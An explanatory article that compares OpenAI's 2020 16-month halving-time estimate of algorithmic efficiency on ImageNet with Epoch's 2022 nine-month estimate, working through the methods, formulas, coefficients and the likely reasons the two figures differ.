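# Epoch's 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress in computer vision and OpenAI's 2020 trend

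## What did OpenAI measure in 2020?

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute or less data. Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. At the AI company OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 model had halved every 16 months. At the research organisation Epoch, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, later estimated a halving every nine months. Both estimates describe past progress in image recognition, measured on the ImageNet test.

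ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with what it shows. By August 2014 it held about 14 million. This section concerns a smaller set, made for a yearly competition that began in 2010. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and used crowdsourced workers to check the labels (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Every image has one correct label. A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which its first guess is the correct label, and its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses.

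The landmark model is AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on about 1.3 million of these images and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet was a natural starting point for a long trend because it won the 2012 competition and, according to Hernandez and Brown, set off the wave of interest in neural networks that followed.

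### Holding performance fixed

Researchers usually report progress on a test like ImageNet as a higher score, without saying how much compute it took. Hernandez and Brown saw two problems with this. Gains in accuracy are hard to interpret, since a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are five points. A higher score may also come from more compute rather than a better method. Computer scientists who study sorting avoid the problem by giving every algorithm the same list and comparing the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown applied the same idea by fixing an accuracy, the performance threshold, and measuring how much compute older and newer models needed to reach it. The halving time is how long algorithmic progress takes to halve that amount.

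Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the same idea by plotting performance against training compute. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left by some factor. Effective compute is the compute a developer actually has multiplied by that factor, which is the amount the developer would have needed to do as well with the methods of the base year. Hernandez and Brown calculated that effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying the roughly 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured over those years. They marked this as more speculative than the rest of their work, since it applies a gain measured on AlexNet's task to very different systems.

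A fixed threshold captures only one kind of progress, the reduction in the compute later researchers need to reach a level of performance that somebody has already reached. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* calls this "catch-up" and separates it from the contribution of better methods to the best performance anyone can get.

### The procedure

Hernandez and Brown retrained the models themselves instead of taking results from the original papers. They mostly used later rewrites of the published models, which came as examples with PyTorch, a programming library. They made few changes to the suggested settings and did little tuning.

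They trained AlexNet first, for 90 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. The retrained network reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, and this became the threshold. (They list 83.0% as the accuracy in the original AlexNet paper.) They then trained the newer architectures and noted the epoch at which each one equalled or beat AlexNet. The compute for each model was a product of three numbers:

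compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs to reach the threshold

Finally, they plotted the models by date and traced the lowest compute at each point in time. Of the 16 models in their appendix, six had the lowest compute to date when they appeared. The dates below come from the study's public tracker, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), and the other columns come from Hernandez and Brown. A gigaflop is a billion FLOP.

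| Model | Date | Epochs to threshold | Gigaflops per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The headline result comes from the first and last rows. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 gigaflops per image, and 90 × 0.77 = 69.3. EfficientNet-b0 took 4 epochs at 0.39 gigaflops per image, and 4 × 0.39 = 1.56. Both used the same number of images per epoch, so the ratio is 69.3 / 1.56, or about 44. Only the ratios are safe to use here, because the unit label on the appendix's absolute totals does not match the formula printed with them.

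The gains had different sources. GoogLeNet used more computation per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer epochs, or passes through the training data. ShuffleNet's gain came more from using less computation per image. EfficientNet-b0 halved the computation per image and cut the number of epochs by a factor of 22. Hernandez and Brown attributed the overall gain to a few design ideas, including sparser connections, batch normalization (which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range) and automated search for good architectures, but did not isolate how much each contributed.

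Some of the best-known models of the period are missing from the record line. VGG-11 ended its training at 86.8% top-5 accuracy, but it used about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the 79.1% threshold. ResNet-50 ended at 92.8%, but it needed about twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet to pass the threshold. A low threshold favours small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which both came out of work on networks small enough for phones. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy, its efficiency in reaching that accuracy rose 2.1-fold with no new idea in the architecture.

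The data for the last point on the line, EfficientNet-b0, also came from a different source than the rest. Mingxing Tan, co-author of *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), supplied the network's training figures by correspondence. Fully trained, it reaches 93.3% top-5 accuracy, so the comparison uses only the early part of its training.

### From 44-fold to 16 months

The halving time is the elapsed time divided by the number of halvings. A 44-fold reduction is log₂(44), or about 5.5 halvings, so over seven years (84 months) the halving time is a little over 15 months. The published figure is 16 months. The difference may come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all six gains in the table, instead of using only the first and last, which gives 15.8 months. The six points lie fairly close to the line, though six is a small number.

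In its announcement of the study, OpenAI took Moore's law to mean that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, or grows about 11-fold over seven years. Better algorithms therefore cut the cost of an AlexNet-level model by a factor about four times as large as hardware did under this assumption. Since the two gains multiply, the cost would have fallen nearly 500-fold in all. The 11-fold figure rests on a convention, but hardware progress has also been measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics processors, the chips on which most of this training runs, released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all of them and every 2.07 years for those common in machine learning. Over seven years these rates give roughly 7-fold and 10-fold, so OpenAI's comparison still holds, and the gap between algorithms and hardware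 is if anything wider.

### Other thresholds and other tasks

A rate measured at one accuracy might not hold at another, so Hernandez and Brown made a "shallow investigation" of a higher threshold, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. They reported a tenfold gain and a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised at how close this was to the AlexNet result.

The 17-month figure is hard to reconstruct. OpenAI's table lists a period of four years for it, but a tenfold gain in four years would mean that the compute needed halved about every 14 months. In OpenAI's tracker, the compute totals for the same comparison differ by a factor of about 23, not ten. These discrepancies don't suggest that progress was slower at the higher threshold, but they make the agreement between 16 and 17 months weak evidence that the choice of threshold doesn't matter. That choice and the use of re-implementations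 are both in dispute in the comparison with Epoch's figure.

Outside image recognition Hernandez and Brown found much faster rates:

| Task | Earlier and later system | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
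| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

Each row compares two systems. Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota results each reflect mainly one research group's work over a short time, and so belong to a different regime from a trend that a whole field produced. The makers of Dota also changed the game about every two weeks during the original ten-month training, and it is hard to determine how much of the original compute went into keeping up with those changes. These comparisons make it plausible that progress on AlexNet's task was not unusually fast, but they do not establish a rate for AI in general, which Hernandez and Brown left as an open question.

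### How firm the number is

OpenAI checked how much the 44-fold gain depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 points. If its training had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The halving time would have changed less, from about 15 months to about 17, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain.

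The other check concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The rate usually stays constant at first and then drops tenfold, and many of the newer models passed the threshold at exactly epoch 31, right after the drop. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every model they trained except AlexNet. A model that then passes at epoch 8 instead of epoch 31 needs just over a quarter of the compute, and they report that the change often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. If the 44-fold gain were two to four times smaller, the halving time would be between 19 and 24 months. This is only an illustration, since the EfficientNet figure came from Tan's run, but that run involved a similar choice. Tan shortened the warm-up, a gentle start to training, from five epochs to one, and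 the network then passed the threshold after four epochs.

The adjustments did not make the newer models look more efficient than they were. Their designers had tuned them for final accuracy rather than for reaching the threshold quickly, so more tuning for the threshold could only have increased the gain. The AlexNet re-implementation also had, as OpenAI understood it, a better starting configuration than the original, which made the baseline look more efficient than it had been in 2012. The learning-rate check shows that a routine choice in the training recipe can shift a model's measured efficiency by one or two halvings, which is as much as the trend produces in 16 to 32 months.

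The method counts the compute used in the final training run but not in the experiments that led to it. This favours EfficientNet-b0 in particular, because Tan and Le found its design through an automated search whose compute is not included in the 1.56 figure.

Hernandez and Brown still believed that their approach understated progress. The 44-fold figure measures progress only after AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods, which might have reached the same threshold with vastly more compute. As an example from another field, they imagined scaling up DQN, a 2013 system for playing Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, and guessed that this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They seem right that the figure understates progress, but the amount is guesswork because nobody ran the older systems at that scale. For some of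 those systems, the compute needed might be so astronomically large that the number would have little meaning.

OpenAI did not offer the trend as a forecast. It wrote that credible forecasting on such questions was "a substantial enterprise", which it would rather leave out than do badly. It discussed what would follow if the trend persisted, and suggested that a slowdown to one halving every five years would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had weakened. OpenAI also promised to keep publicly tracking the most efficient models and invited other researchers to submit results. A copy of the tracker made in January 2025 shows that it was last changed on 1 June 2020 and that its image-recognition entries end with EfficientNet.

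Hernandez and Brown proposed using scaling laws to account for the capabilities their measure did not count, but they did not do this themselves. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size or data. With such a formula for an old method, a researcher can estimate how much compute it would have needed to match a new one, without training it at that scale or waiting for a model that uses less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu took a similar approach when they based their statistical model of ImageNet results on the form of such laws.

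## How did Epoch get from published ImageNet results to nine months?

Erdil and Besiroglu collected ImageNet accuracies that other researchers had reported over about a decade, rather than training networks as Hernandez and Brown had. They estimated the compute and the number of training images behind each result, then fitted a single formula to the whole set. Economists call this kind of formula a production function. It relates an output, such as a harvest, to its inputs, such as land and labour, and it can allow for methods that improve over time and get more out of the same inputs. In Epoch's version, the output is top-1 accuracy, the inputs are compute and training images, and the productivity of each input depends on the calendar year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the same approach to text systems.

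The formula uses the year as a stand-in for better methods. It has no term for architecture or training technique, so anything that raised accuracy over time at a given level of compute and data counts as algorithmic progress, including closer tuning to ImageNet.

### The dataset

The data build on a collection by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), who studied how strongly progress in deep learning depends on computing power in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They found 166 ImageNet models in 127 papers, but could work out the computation for only 62 because many papers gave no details. Erdil and Besiroglu extended this collection and give a total of 124 models. Their wording doesn't make clear whether that total describes the old collection or the extended one, but it is almost certainly the extended one, since 124 matches neither of the earlier model counts. On Epoch's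 website, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, write of "over a hundred" models in one place and "a hundred" in another, which look like loose roundings of 124.

Epoch's researchers took at most three of the top models from any one paper, which keeps a paper with many variants from dominating the fit. They used only results reported in the original publications, because they considered the performance reported for re-implementations unreliable. They also excluded models that involve neural architecture search, the automated search for good designs, because they expected such models to respond differently to extra compute. OpenAI's dataset, by contrast, relied mostly on re-implementations and ended with EfficientNet-b0, which was produced by such a search.

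### Estimating the compute

Most papers do not report the total compute of a training run, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. They took two methods from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, who credit both to a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, the same Hernandez who later measured OpenAI's trend. One method counts operations:

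training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × epochs × training images

A forward pass is the computation that turns one image into a guess. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations. The two passes together therefore take about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone, which explains the factor of three. For example, a network that needs a billion FLOP per forward pass and trains for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images uses about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The study's figure for AlexNet is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

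The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that the training run achieves. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 30% when they had no better information. Thompson and colleagues list Nvidia's 1080 Ti, a common graphics processor, at about 10.6 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, one 1080 Ti would perform about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in a day, a little over half of AlexNet's total.

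These estimates are rough, but if every one were too high by the same factor, the halving time would not change, because it depends only on the ratio of compute between models. An error that changes over time is more serious. If later training runs used their chips at well above 30% of peak, the method would understate their compute and therefore overstate algorithmic progress.

### The formula

Leaving out random noise, the formula is:

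accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_Year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_Year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which keeps the predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%. Compute is measured as a multiple of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and data as a multiple of its 1.28 million training images. The logarithms of compute and data are therefore both zero for AlexNet, and the year terms are zero in 2012.

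Because the formula multiplies the two parts, either one can limit accuracy. More compute raises σ(C) towards 1, but accuracy cannot exceed σ(D), so a network with too few training images eventually stops improving, however long it trains.

The formula resembles a scaling law once accuracy is high. When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e⁻ˣ, and the error rate becomes approximately:

error ≈ A × compute^(−α_compute) + B × data^(−β_data)

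This is the form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, with two changes. Epoch's version uses compute instead of network size, because Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute fitted their data better. It also lets A and B, which are constants in a standard scaling law, change from year to year as methods improve. The approximation is less accurate at the low end, where it gives AlexNet an error of 58%, against 39% from the full formula.

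### The coefficients

Erdil and Besiroglu chose the coefficients that best fitted the reported accuracies, with a mild pull towards zero to keep the estimates stable. They obtained these values:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Effective compute of AlexNet's run in 2012 | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_Year | Yearly gain in the use of compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
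| α_compute | Effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | Effective data of AlexNet's run in 2012 | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_Year | Yearly gain in the use of data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | Effect of more training images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The heading of the published table calls the intervals 95%, while the text beside it speaks of 90% intervals.

AlexNet is the easiest case to work through because everything except α₁ and β₁ drops out. Since σ(0.889) is 0.709 and σ(1.783) is 0.856, the formula predicts a top-1 accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856 = 0.607, or about 61%. AlexNet reached roughly 63%. In the formula, unlimited compute would have raised accuracy only to about 86% with AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012.

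The same example shows what the other coefficients mean. Doubling AlexNet's compute raises the prediction from 60.7% to 62.5%, while doubling the number of images raises it only to 61.0%. Changing the year from 2012 to 2013, with the same network and inputs, raises it to 63.6%, so at this level a year of better methods raises the prediction more than doubling compute does.

That comparison requires separating the effect of the year from the effect of compute, which is difficult because compute increased over time. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of milestone systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. Epoch could separate the two effects only because models from the same year used different amounts of compute. The evidence on data is weaker because more than half of the models trained on the same set of images. The interval for β_Year includes zero,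 so the fit does not establish that researchers got better at using data.

### From coefficients to nine months

The halving time is the number of years, t, in which better methods add as much to C as a doubling of compute would:

α_Year × t = α_compute × ln 2

t = ln 2 × α_compute / α_Year = 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years

This is about 8.1 months, based on the single best set of coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu's published figure of nine months comes from a bootstrap. They refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data, and the halving times averaged 8.95 months. This average is higher than 8.1 because α_Year is in the denominator, so resamples in which it is small produce very long halving times. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

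Epoch's formula does not include accuracy, so it gives the same halving time for effective compute at every level of accuracy, whereas OpenAI had to choose a performance threshold. The halving time is also the same in every year, because α_Year is a constant. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models, most of them from later years, to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn against taking their result as evidence that progress was steady.

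The nine-month estimate also excludes any improvement in the use of data. Adding the small β_Year term would shorten the halving time at AlexNet's level from 8.1 months to about 7.6. This combined figure does depend on accuracy, because the balance between the two parts of the formula changes as models improve.

The paper also expresses the result as a yearly rate, giving the growth of effective compute as 100.96% a year. This percentage is the ratio α_Year/α_compute, averaged over the bootstrap, and it measures growth in the natural logarithm of compute, not in compute itself. An increase of 1.0096 in the logarithm multiplies compute by e^1.0096, or about 2.7. If effective compute only doubled each year, the halving time would be 12 months, not nine. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* supports this reading. It lists the same estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is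 a factor of 2.5 and corresponds to a halving time of nine months. The paper's figure for data, 37.64% a year, needs the same conversion and comes to a factor of about 1.46.

A much simpler calculation from two years earlier gives a similar rate. Thompson and colleagues added a yearly trend to their analysis of 51 ImageNet models and found that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to about ten times the computing power, which implies a halving time of about 11 months. This is not independent confirmation, because Epoch's dataset grew out of theirs, and they measured the computation for one pass through the network rather than for a whole training run. But it suggests that a rate of this size does not depend on Epoch's particular formula. Thompson and colleagues cautioned that the gains might apply less at the cutting edge, and that finding better algorithms might itself take more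 computing power.

### How much of the improvement came from algorithms?

A halving time measures how fast methods improved, but not how much of the rise in accuracy they account for. Separating the factors' contributions is hard because the formula doesn't simply add them, so each factor's contribution depends on what has already changed.

The formula predicts that accuracy rises from 60.7% for AlexNet to 72.3% for a model three years newer that uses six times as much compute and the same images, a gain of 11.6 points. Better algorithms add 8.1 points and compute adds 3.5 if the year is changed first, but the split is 7.0 and 4.6 if compute is changed first. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives algorithms 7.6 points and compute 4.1, or 65% and 35% of the total.

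With these round inputs, the formula gives almost the same split that Erdil and Besiroglu report for the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which is 64.9% for algorithms and 35.1% for compute. Their percentages therefore look sound, but the 23.7-point reduction in error they list for that step appears to be a mistake. Other rows in their table give reductions of 24.2 points from AlexNet to BiT-L, a later model, and 10.4 points from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, which leaves 13.8 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

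Erdil and Besiroglu compared 11 pairs of models this way, including the five below. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet-50, and BiT-L and ViT-e are larger, newer models trained on many more images.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
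| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

The share for algorithms ranges from 24.9% to 70.6% across the 11 pairs. In their summary, Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, which is closest to the splits in the rows that run from AlexNet to the newest models. A plain average of all 11 pairs gives about 43% compute, 41% algorithms and 17% data, but the pairs overlap so much that both sets of numbers are only rough. The split barely changes when Erdil and Besiroglu measure improvement in log-odds (the logarithm of accuracy divided by error) instead of percentage points.

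Erdil and Besiroglu note that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. Algorithms' share falls in the later comparisons because compute and data grew so much between those models. The falling share isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, because the formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant pace.

They also divided the algorithmic share into two kinds of progress. Compute-augmenting progress, the contribution of α_Year in the formula, acts like having more compute. Data-augmenting progress, the contribution of β_Year, acts like having more training images. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, compute-augmenting progress accounts for 59.7% of the total improvement and data-augmenting progress for 5.2%. In all 11 pairs, compute-augmenting progress is four to 11 times as large as data-augmenting progress and makes up at least about 80% of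 the algorithmic share.

The factor falls from about 11 for the step to ResNet-50 to between six and seven for the step from AlexNet to ViT-e. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute-augmenting ideas may have become less important as compute budgets grew. But the formula would produce some decline whatever kinds of ideas researchers had, because σ(C) flattens as effective compute grows, so each further gain in compute efficiency adds less accuracy.

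## Why did Epoch's figure come out faster than OpenAI's?

The two halving times differ by a factor of about 1.8. Over the seven years that OpenAI studied, its 16-month halving time cuts the compute needed about 38-fold, while Epoch's nine-month halving time cuts it about 650-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap to OpenAI's low performance threshold and its reliance on re-implementations that may have benefited from newer software. Epoch AI's summary of the study mentions only the threshold. Either problem would make OpenAI's figure too slow, and the published numbers allow a rough test of both.

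### The performance threshold

The first argument is that better methods seem to contribute more when the accuracy threshold is higher. An old model can reach a low threshold with modestly more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. It may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a high threshold, or may never reach it, in which case better methods seem to contribute almost everything. AlexNet's accuracy is low by later standards, so a comparison at that level could miss much of the progress.

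Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with halving times at five levels of top-1 accuracy:

| Threshold (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They conclude that the choice of threshold can change the result about tenfold, but nearly all of that range comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. At 60%, which is close to AlexNet's level, it is still under eight months. If the low threshold were the main reason for OpenAI's slower figure, Epoch's model should give a halving time much closer to 16 months at 60%.

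The five rows also appear to be the fitted model's predictions rather than separate measurements, since the published coefficients give about 7.7, 7.4, 6.6 and 5.0 months for the first four rows when applied to the years 2012 to 2019 and AlexNet's number of training images. In that model, the threshold matters only because of β_Year, the coefficient for better use of data. The interval for β_Year includes zero, so the fit does not establish that the threshold matters.

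The drop to 0.67 months comes from a limit on accuracy in the formula. With AlexNet's 1.28 million images, accuracy can't exceed about 86% using 2012 methods or 87% using 2019 methods, however much compute a model uses. Getting just below the limit takes an enormous amount of compute, and raising the limit slightly removes most of that requirement. The last row probably reflects how close 88% is to the limit more than faster innovation.

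OpenAI's results at two thresholds don't settle whether progress was faster at the higher one. The reported halving time was 16 months at AlexNet's level and 17 at ResNet-50's, which also seems to count against the first reason. But the 17-month figure is shaky, because the data behind it are inconsistent and would fit 11 to 14 months as well.

Epoch's paper also misstates the threshold by giving AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7%, which is the error rate for an average of seven networks. The corresponding accuracy is 63.3%, and the paper's appendix correctly uses about 63%, so the mistake does not seem to affect the estimates. OpenAI's actual threshold corresponds to a lower top-1 accuracy. For the library's retrained network, PyTorch's *alexnet* documentation page lists a top-5 accuracy of 79.07%, which matches OpenAI's threshold, and a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%.

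### What Epoch's model implies at AlexNet's level

Expressing the threshold as top-1 accuracy makes the two studies directly comparable. OpenAI measured how much the compute needed to reach this accuracy fell between 2012 and 2019, and Epoch's formula predicts the same quantity. The prediction below is calculated from Epoch's published coefficients and does not appear in its paper.

The formula multiplies a compute part by a data part. With AlexNet's images, the data part is 85.6% in 2012, so the compute part must be 56.5 / 85.6, or 66.0%. The same steps for 2019 give:

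| | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Data part, with 1.28 million images | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| Compute part needed for 56.5% accuracy | 66.0% | 64.8% |
| Compute needed, as a multiple of AlexNet's | 0.23 | 0.00012 |

In Epoch's model, the compute needed falls about 1,900-fold, or about 11 halvings. OpenAI observed a 44-fold fall over the same period, or five and a half halvings. The exact accuracy threshold hardly matters, since the fall in Epoch's model is about 2,100-fold at 63.3% accuracy.

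The 44-fold saving is a lower bound, because Hernandez and Brown did little tuning for the threshold. But to explain the gap with Epoch's figure, tuning would have to reduce compute by another factor of 44. EfficientNet-b0 passed the threshold after four training epochs, and it would have had to pass within a tenth of an epoch. A smaller network might have done better than EfficientNet-b0, but a further 44-fold saving seems implausible.

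The formula doesn't apply at this level. For 2019, it predicts about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP for the whole training run, enough to train EfficientNet-b0 on about 48,000 images, less than 4% of the training set. A network trained on all 1.28 million images once with that much compute could use only about 15 million FLOP per forward pass. That is roughly a tenth of what ShuffleNet uses, and ShuffleNet needed at least 20 passes through the images.

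Erdil and Besiroglu warn against this kind of extrapolation. Their dataset consists of the best models from each paper, and few researchers in 2019 were trying to match AlexNet with very little compute. In an online discussion of the study, one of the two added that techniques for large models often perform worse than older methods when scaled down. These points support the model, but they also mean that the nine-month figure applies only to models of roughly the sizes that researchers were publishing. OpenAI's direct measurement is the better guide to the compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy.

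### Retrained models and newer software

The second reason is progress in the software that runs networks on graphics processors. Nvidia's cuDNN and cuBLAS libraries, for example, which provide fast versions of standard operations, improved over the decade. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an old network retrained with new software benefits from some of this progress. The old network then looks better than it was, so the measured gain is too small.

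OpenAI, however, counted operations. A faster library performs the same multiplications in less time, so the count doesn't change. Hernandez and Brown say they did not count gains from better use of the processors or from faster low-level code. They cite a public contest, DAWNBench, in which such gains helped cut the cost of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. But these savings fall outside both studies' definition of compute.

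Faster software could still have inflated Epoch's figure, because Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 30% utilisation when they inferred compute from training time. If utilisation rose over the years, their estimate would include the rise as algorithmic progress.

This error is probably too small to explain the gap. A halving time of nine months means about 13 halvings in a decade. If utilisation doubled in that time and Epoch had estimated every model's compute from training time, one of those halvings would be spurious, and the corrected halving time would be about 10 months. According to the paper, the estimates are based mainly on each model's architecture, dataset size and number of epochs, so the real effect is likely smaller.

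A better starting configuration for AlexNet is a clearer case, because it can reduce the number of epochs and therefore the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown believed that their re-implementation had this advantage. For it to turn nine months into 16, the original AlexNet would have to have needed about 15 times as much compute as the retrained one to reach the threshold. Both versions trained for roughly 90 epochs, and a single original network reached 81.8% top-5 accuracy, against 79.1% for the retrained one. About one point of that lead probably comes from averaging predictions over several crops of each image. The original therefore seems to have passed the threshold within the same 90 epochs, which makes a large bias unlikely.

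Re-implementation also changes results in other ways. PyTorch's AlexNet follows a later variant of the design and a simplified training recipe. Some of the newer networks that OpenAI retrained, MobileNet v2 and two versions of ShuffleNet, ended 2.3 to 3.5 points below the top-1 accuracy in the original papers. Weak versions of new networks would lead to an underestimate of progress, while a weak AlexNet would have the opposite effect. The net effect on the 44-fold gain is uncertain. However, at least the last point on OpenAI's line, EfficientNet-b0, does not depend on a re-implementation, because its training figures came from one of the network's designers.

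### Other differences between the two methods

OpenAI's trend follows the record holders, the models with the lowest compute at each date, while Epoch's formula describes an average trend across all the models in its dataset. In OpenAI's own data, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of compute against year of publication gives a halving time of about 14 months for all 16 models in the appendix and 16 months for the six record holders. This suggests that the choice of models explains only a small part of the gap between the two estimates.

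Excluding architecture search, as Epoch did, makes even less difference. EfficientNet-b0 is the only record holder that came from such a search. Without it, OpenAI's trend ends with ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018, after a 25-fold gain in six years. That is about 4.6 halvings in 72 months, or one every 15.5 months.

The effect of early stopping is harder to judge. Epoch compared complete training runs, and designers tune their networks for those. OpenAI stopped training once a network matched AlexNet's accuracy, so it may have missed some of the improvement. OpenAI's other comparison, at ResNet-50's accuracy, comes closer to complete training, since EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of EfficientNet-b0, needed 71 epochs to reach that level. But that comparison gave the uncertain 17-month figure, so it can't show how much early stopping matters.

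The two datasets also cover different periods. OpenAI's ends in 2019, while Epoch's continues into the 2020s and is concentrated in the later years. If progress sped up after 2019, Epoch's average would be faster even if both methods were sound. Fitting Epoch's formula only to models published by 2019 would test this, but Erdil and Besiroglu do not report such a fit. Both this explanation and the one from early stopping remain conjecture.

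### Gains that grow with compute

Both studies summarise progress as a single rate. This is enough if a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor for every model. If the factor is greater for larger models, the rate depends on the scale of the models measured, and OpenAI measured at a much smaller scale than most of Epoch's models.

The most direct evidence comes from language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team, which includes the Thompson whose ImageNet data Epoch extended, tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most components improved efficiency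 by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an older design for processing text, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual results.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The Transformer improved faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match it at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a higher level. A Transformer without most of the later refinements improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the growing advantage seems to come from the basic design.

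Extending these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives an estimated total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The better balance also matters more at larger scales.

This makes a single halving time hard to define. A 7.9-fold saving is three halvings and a 29-fold saving is nearly five, so the same invention over the same number of years gives halving times that differ by a factor of 1.6. That is close to the ratio between 16 and nine months. The result also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers with one further refinement would show efficiency gains growing 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but a constant twofold gain compared with ordinary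 Transformers.

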